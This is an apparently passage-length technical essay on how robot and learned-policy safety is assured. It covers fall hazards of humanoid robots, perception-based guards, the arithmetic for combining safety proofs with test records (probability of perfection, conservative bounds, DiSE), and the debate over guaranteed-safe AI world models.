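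An earlier version of Digit shows how a guard can cause this hazard. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added a safety controller outside the robot, and how the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. The company later moved the controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that such a stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

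Under predictive shielding, standing still counts as a safe state for a humanoid only while its balance controller works. The backup therefore depends on the motors, the battery and the balancing software, which is much more to verify than a brake. If the battery fails mid-stride, the only protection left is the distance between the robot and people. A robot 1.75 m tall can hit somebody 1.75 m away by falling from a standstill, so the required gap has to grow by at least the robot's height.

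Some manufacturers change the hardware instead. Mint describes a humanoid from Neura Robotics designed to collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance, and robots from Dexmate with a heavy wheeled base rather than legs.

A safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. It will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It would therefore not cover a humanoid in a home or a public hospital corridor.

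### Harms that stopping does not prevent

An arm that has trapped somebody's hand against a table may keep pressing after it stops. A robot helping a patient to stand can't safely freeze or let go halfway. Stopping can also create a new danger, such as a delivery robot blocking an emergency exit.

For each declared failure, the designer has to identify a safe state and a backup that can reach it. The arm might back away from the table, and the robot helping the patient might lower them into a chair. These backups are more complicated than braking and depend on more sensors, so they are harder to verify.

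Some failures have nothing to do with the robot's motion. The hospital robot can keep a safe distance from everyone on the way and still deliver the wrong medicine. A barrier function of position and speed can't detect that mistake, but a barcode check at the patient's bed could.

### Guards that rely on learned perception

A simple distance sensor can stop the robot for any solid object in its field of view, whether or not software recognises it. This protects a person in an unusual posture, but the robot also stops for trolleys and curtains. A learned detector that recognises people can reduce these needless stops, but it sometimes misses a person.

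In Agarwal's experiments, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name in 6 of 624 episodes, and the filter guarded a different object. That is about 1%, too many to keep failures below one in 100,000 unless the policy itself would cause the declared failure in at most one in 1,000 of these episodes. The overall collision rate was the same as with corrected names, so it did not reveal the error.

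*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output, to identify the object the robot is trying to reach. The filter treats all other objects as obstacles and tracks them as they move. If the attention isn't clearly concentrated on one object, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. If no safe action exists, the robot makes an emergency stop.

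With moving obstacles, the robot collided in 14% to 34% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks, compared with 50% to 91% when it used a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. But the guard is no longer independent of the policy. If the policy mistook a person's hand for the cup it was supposed to grasp, the guard would remove the hand from its list of obstacles.

Agility plans to use learned perception in its next robot, Digit v5, which is meant to work near people without barriers. Software on NVIDIA's hardware will detect people, so the safety claim will depend partly on the share of people it misses. The first units are due to reach customers in December 2026, and wider deployment will follow once the company has gathered operational and safety data, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*.

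## Combining proofs and tests into one failure probability

The safety proof for a braking controller holds only if the floor is dry, the distance sensor is accurate and nobody runs. The overall failure probability therefore has to include the chance that one of these assumptions is false. If the hospital robot meets a wet floor on one delivery in 2,000, the certificate alone can't show that the robot fails less than once in 2,000 deliveries.

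### The assumption inequality

In any run that ends in harm, either all the assumptions of the proof held or at least one of them failed. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(harm while all assumptions hold).

The last term is zero for a hard guarantee and equals the permitted failure rate for a certificate built from samples. The inequality is conservative because it counts every run with a failed assumption as harmful.

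The braking proof relies on six kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | In the braking proof | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The brakes slow the robot by 3 m/s² | The floor is wet or the brakes are worn |
| Disturbance limits | People approach at no more than 1.5 m/s | A child runs at 3 m/s, so the required gap grows from 1.725 m to 2.775 m |
| Sensing | The robot never overestimates the gap | A person lies below the sensor's field of view |
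| Timing | The brakes act within 0.2 seconds | They take 0.3 seconds, so the gap for a person standing still grows from 0.675 m to 0.825 m |
| Specification | Harm means that the moving robot touches a person | The robot pushes a trolley into someone |
| Checking software | The verifier has no bugs and models the computer's arithmetic correctly | The verifier ignores rounding |

More advanced certificates have similar lists of assumptions. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) let a neural network propose a sequence of actions and check it against a stored backup plan. Their safety theorem holds however badly the network is trained, but it assumes exact equations of motion, a correct measurement of the state, a safe plan at the start, and a final region in which a simple controller can keep the robot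 safe. For two of their four simulated systems, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, they checked the final region numerically at densely sampled points. A fault between those points could invalidate the proof, so this part of the certificate depends on testing.

### A wet floor

Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.3 m during the delay and 0.75 m while braking, so it needs a gap of 1.05 m. If it waits until the gap is 0.675 m, as in the original proof, it hits the person at 1.06 m/s. If one delivery in 2,000 involves a wet floor, the bound on the failure rate is 50 times the limit of one in 100,000.

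An operator can tighten the bound by multiplying each assumption's failure rate by the chance that harm follows. The robot can strike someone only in a close encounter, which happens on one delivery in 100. If wet floors and close encounters are independent, they coincide on one delivery in 200,000, which is half the limit of one in 100,000. But a wet floor often has a cleaner on it, so the two may well not be independent, and the operator would have to count how often they occur together.

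Even so, the proof makes the evidence much easier to collect. Testers can measure how well the floor grips the wheels instead of running hundreds of thousands of deliveries to see whether the robot hits anyone. Every ordinary stop gives a reading, even when nobody is nearby. The readings also show when the safety margin is shrinking, such as when braking drops from 4 m/s² to 3.1 m/s². Counting collisions doesn't show this, because a delivery counts as collision-free whether the robot stopped with a metre to spare or a centimetre.

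The robot can also monitor its grip, for example by braking briefly at the start of each corridor. If the floor is slippery, it can slow to 1.15 m/s, so that it can stop within 0.675 m with half the braking. To reduce the rate of undetected wet floors from one in 2,000 deliveries to one in 100,000, the monitor may miss at most 2% of wet floors. Detecting 149 wet floors in a row would show this at 95% confidence. Testers can wet a floor 149 times without endangering anyone, but they should also test other slippery substances, such as soup and floor polish.

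That one assumption would use up the whole allowance of one failure in 100,000 deliveries. If the six kinds of assumption shared the allowance equally, each could fail undetected on at most one delivery in 600,000. The operator can avoid using any of it on wet floors by assuming the weaker braking from the start. The robot then keeps a gap of 1.05 m everywhere and works more slowly on dry floors.

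### The probability of perfection

A bug in the verifier or a mistake in the specification is present on every delivery, unlike a wet floor, so no one can measure how often such a fault occurs. An assessor can only judge from the evidence how likely the system is to have no such fault.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call this the "probability of perfection". A program is perfect in this sense if it contains no fault that could cause the declared failure. It may still have other faults, such as a misspelled error message. If p is the probability that the program is perfect and f is its failure rate per demand if it isn't, the probability that it survives n independent demands is

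p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n.

The first term covers the case where the program is perfect and never fails, however many demands it receives. The second covers the case where the program is faulty but handles all n demands without triggering its fault. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below p.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the hospital robot's braking guard has no fault that could lead to a strike. Suppose also that a faulty guard would cause a strike once in 100,000 deliveries. The table compares this guard with one that certainly has such a fault.

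| Deliveries | Chance of no strike, faulty guard | Chance of no strike, guard with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 90.0% |

At five nines per delivery, a large fleet will therefore almost certainly have a failure within a million deliveries. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the system fails only once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in any car is only 5%. No feasible test could show a failure rate low enough to make a failure unlikely across all those trips, but good evidence that the system has no dangerous fault would be enough.

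A high p doesn't limit the damage if the program is faulty. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. They therefore still want realistic tests, because a single one would have exposed that defect.

### Adding a test record to a proof

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine p with a test record when nobody knows f. After r demands without a failure, the chance of surviving n more is

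(p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^(r + n)) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^r).

They then choose the f that makes this chance as low as possible. A fault that often causes failures would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one that almost never does will probably not cause a failure in the next n demands, so the worst f lies in between. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other set of beliefs about f gives a lower chance, so the assessor only has to justify p.

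The robot has now completed 299,572 deliveries without a strike. For an assessor who had no prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it completes the next 100,000 without one is 75%. If the assessor was 50% sure before the test that the robot had no dangerous fault, the chance is at least 92%. It is lowest if the possible fault would cause a strike about once in 272,000 deliveries.

The same reasoning improves the predicted odds for a staged deployment. By the formula with no prior opinion, a robot that has made 3,000 deliveries without a strike has only a 1% chance of reaching 300,000 without one. If p is 0.9, the chance is at least 90%. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that aircraft certification already works this way. Flight tests cover perhaps 1,000 flights, far too few to predict safety over an aircraft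 type's whole service life. But together with a high p, they can justify flying a small fleet for the first six months, which then provides evidence for flying a larger fleet.

### Evidence for p

Bertolino and Strigini accept that most software has almost no chance of being perfect. They find a chance p above 90% plausible in two cases. One is a very simple program that its developers have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. The other is a narrow claim about a specific dangerous behaviour, backed by a formal proof or equally rigorous checks.

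Turning "plausible" into a number requires statistics. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using data on similar products from the same process, or the share of faults that a verification method usually catches. Suppose programs of this kind contain an average of two dangerous faults before verification, and the method catches 99% of them. The expected number left is 0.02, so p is at least 98%. But developers rarely collect such figures, and an old program that never failed may still have had faults. Strigini and Povyakalo partly solve this second problem by allowing for programs that are almost perfect, with a failure rate very close to zero.

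Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements in the aviation standard DO-178C might ever fail because of a flaw those requirements were meant to prevent. Their answers would be a start, but people are generally poor at estimating the probability of events they rarely see.

For a large neural network, p is close to zero. Corsi and colleagues' verifier found unsafe inputs for policies that had completed 100 trials without a collision, and vision-language-action models fail in many slightly altered scenes. With p at zero, the survival formula reduces to (1 − f)^n, and the developer has only the trials as evidence. A small network that a verifier has checked over its whole input region is a better candidate for a higher p. So is a guard around a large network, provided the guard's safety doesn't depend on the network's output.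 The assessor then assigns p to the guard and its assumptions, without claiming that the policy is perfect.

### Doubt about a tested failure rate

An assessor who can't claim perfection may still believe that the failure rate is below some limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out what that belief is worth. If y is the limit and x is the assessor's doubt that the system meets it, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

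x + y − xy.

In the worst case, the system's failure probability equals the limit if the assessor is right, and the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong.

If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the formula gives a failure probability of about one in 100, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers argue that the same 99% confidence justifies complete confidence in a rate below one in 1,000, which the formula does not support. To support one in 1,000, the assessor could be 99.91% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000.

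This bound is pessimistic because it allows for a system that always fails, which any test would expose. Bishop and colleagues note that a long record without failures makes the bound less pessimistic. But relying on that record requires its own assumptions, including that the trials represent real use and that the detector notices every failure. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that these assumptions are wrong, running ten times as many trials with the same detector doesn't reduce that doubt. The assumption inequality therefore applies to tests as well as proofs.

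The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows how engineers can work around such doubt. Its main protection system ran on software and was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. They reviewed the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware system behind it. Extensive testing later supported the weaker figure with high confidence. A robot developer can likewise set a looser failure target for the learned policy and a stricter one for a simple guard, but has to show that the two don't fail in the same situations.

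### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

A developer can also divide the inputs between proof and testing. Suppose a proof covers all situations except a share w of those the system will meet. If the failure rate in that remaining share is f_R, the overall rate is w · f_R. To show at 95% confidence that the overall rate is below τ, testers need about

3w / τ

trials without a failure, all drawn from the unproved share. If w is already below τ, they need none.

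Ray and Thakkar (September 2026) build a tool around this idea in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* For a target of one failure in a billion, they calculate that a proof covering 99.9% of the inputs cuts the number of test runs needed from three billion to three million. For a target of one failure in 100,000, a proof covering 99% of the inputs would cut it from 299,572 to 2,995.

Their tool, DiSE, repeatedly splits the inputs at the program's own branching points. For each region, it uses an automated solver to try to prove that every input there gives the same result. Where the solver fails, DiSE runs the program on random inputs from that region. In one example, a small safety monitor, a single call to the solver proves the result for inputs that carry 99.43% of the probability. DiSE then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run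 sampled from all inputs.

Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on 126 programs from a software-verification competition. It gave an exact failure probability for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that used only proofs and none for plain sampling. DiSE isn't always better, because its typical margin of error was 0.0030, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling. It helps most when failures are rare and concentrated in a small part of the input space.

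DiSE can't yet handle a robot policy. It works on deterministic programs with a finite set of whole-number inputs, and its evaluation excluded competition programs that used decimal arithmetic, which neural networks rely on. It also requires the exact frequency of each input. An operator would have to estimate w from records of real deliveries, and that estimate could be wrong too. If the bounds on w and on the failure rate each hold with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95%. The 99% example then needs 3,688 trials instead of 2,995, plus the observations needed to estimate w.

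The earlier plan to stage 2,995 encounters with crash-test dummies uses the same arithmetic. The staged encounters represent 1% of deliveries, and simple physics rules out a strike on the other 99%.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems. Instead of relying on testing, it proposes extending proof-based assurance to AI in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the braking robot, the world model is the equations of motion with a limit on walking speed, the specification is the rule against touching anyone while moving, and the proof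 is the algebra showing that h never becomes negative.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, so the proposal is compatible with the calculations above.

The most serious objection is that nobody can show the world model to be accurate enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong. He also thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools.

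Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main example is the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. In terms of the assumption inequality, even a perfect proof about the software would remove only that part of the risk and leave the other 80%.

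Dickson also doubts that anyone could tell whether a proof applies to a particular machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. In practice, a braking proof that assumes new brake pads gives little assurance about a robot with worn ones, so the operator has to keep inspecting the robot.

### Replies to the objection

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a model only has to include enough detail for the property in question, and can leave the rest of the world uncertain. For example, the braking proof allows for any movement by people up to a speed limit, without predicting where they will walk. Monitors can also check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the system runs, and switch to a safe fallback if they don't.

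Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies. One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't produce certain listed pathogens. For a robot, "never touches a standing person while moving" is similarly narrow, and far easier to prove than "never harms anyone". But every harm outside the narrow property needs separate evidence.

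Defenders also say that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. This works better for a guard than for a policy that is useful because it learns things nobody could specify.

Dickson says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers only wanted rough estimates of failure rates from formal models. A robot operator who only wants such estimates can accept most of his criticism and still use proofs. A proof that holds on a dry floor guarantees nothing about the physical world by itself, but it is useful to someone who knows how often floors are wet.

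Model errors build up over time, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability ε at each step, it is right for n steps in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n. A small error rate per step becomes a much larger one per task, as it did for certificates built from sampled states, although many of these errors would be harmless.

### Evidence since 2024

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can learn world models with a measurable error and verify their behaviour against them. It cites research in which agents learned such models and used them to improve their policies with safety guarantees. A measured error could be used directly in the assumption inequality. But we can't infer the error on wet floors from a measurement made on dry ones, so the measurement has the same weakness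 as any other test.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that cites 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model could also predict 1,999 of 2,000 stops correctly (99.95%) and still be wrong about the one on the wet floor.

AI systems can now write world models, but these are often inaccurate, which limits how much work this saves. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* tested this in November 2026. Of 135 world models that language models wrote for games, 134 passed an automatic check of mathematical validity, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version of the game. The language models often invented rules or options that the game didn't have. When they described open-ended situations,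 most left out things they should have included, such as a person with a stake in the outcome. A verifier would accept such a model and could then use it to prove a system safe, even though the model doesn't match the real world.

An exact match is a strict standard, and some of the differences may not affect safety. The experiment also used symbolic games and situations, so it doesn't show how well AI can model a robot's brakes. But it supports Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications.

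The main attempt to put the proposal into practice has also changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its modelling and verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that it made more sense to expand the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Engineers in both fields can build models from code and circuit designs that people wrote, but a robot developer has no such design to work from when modelling patients in a corridor.
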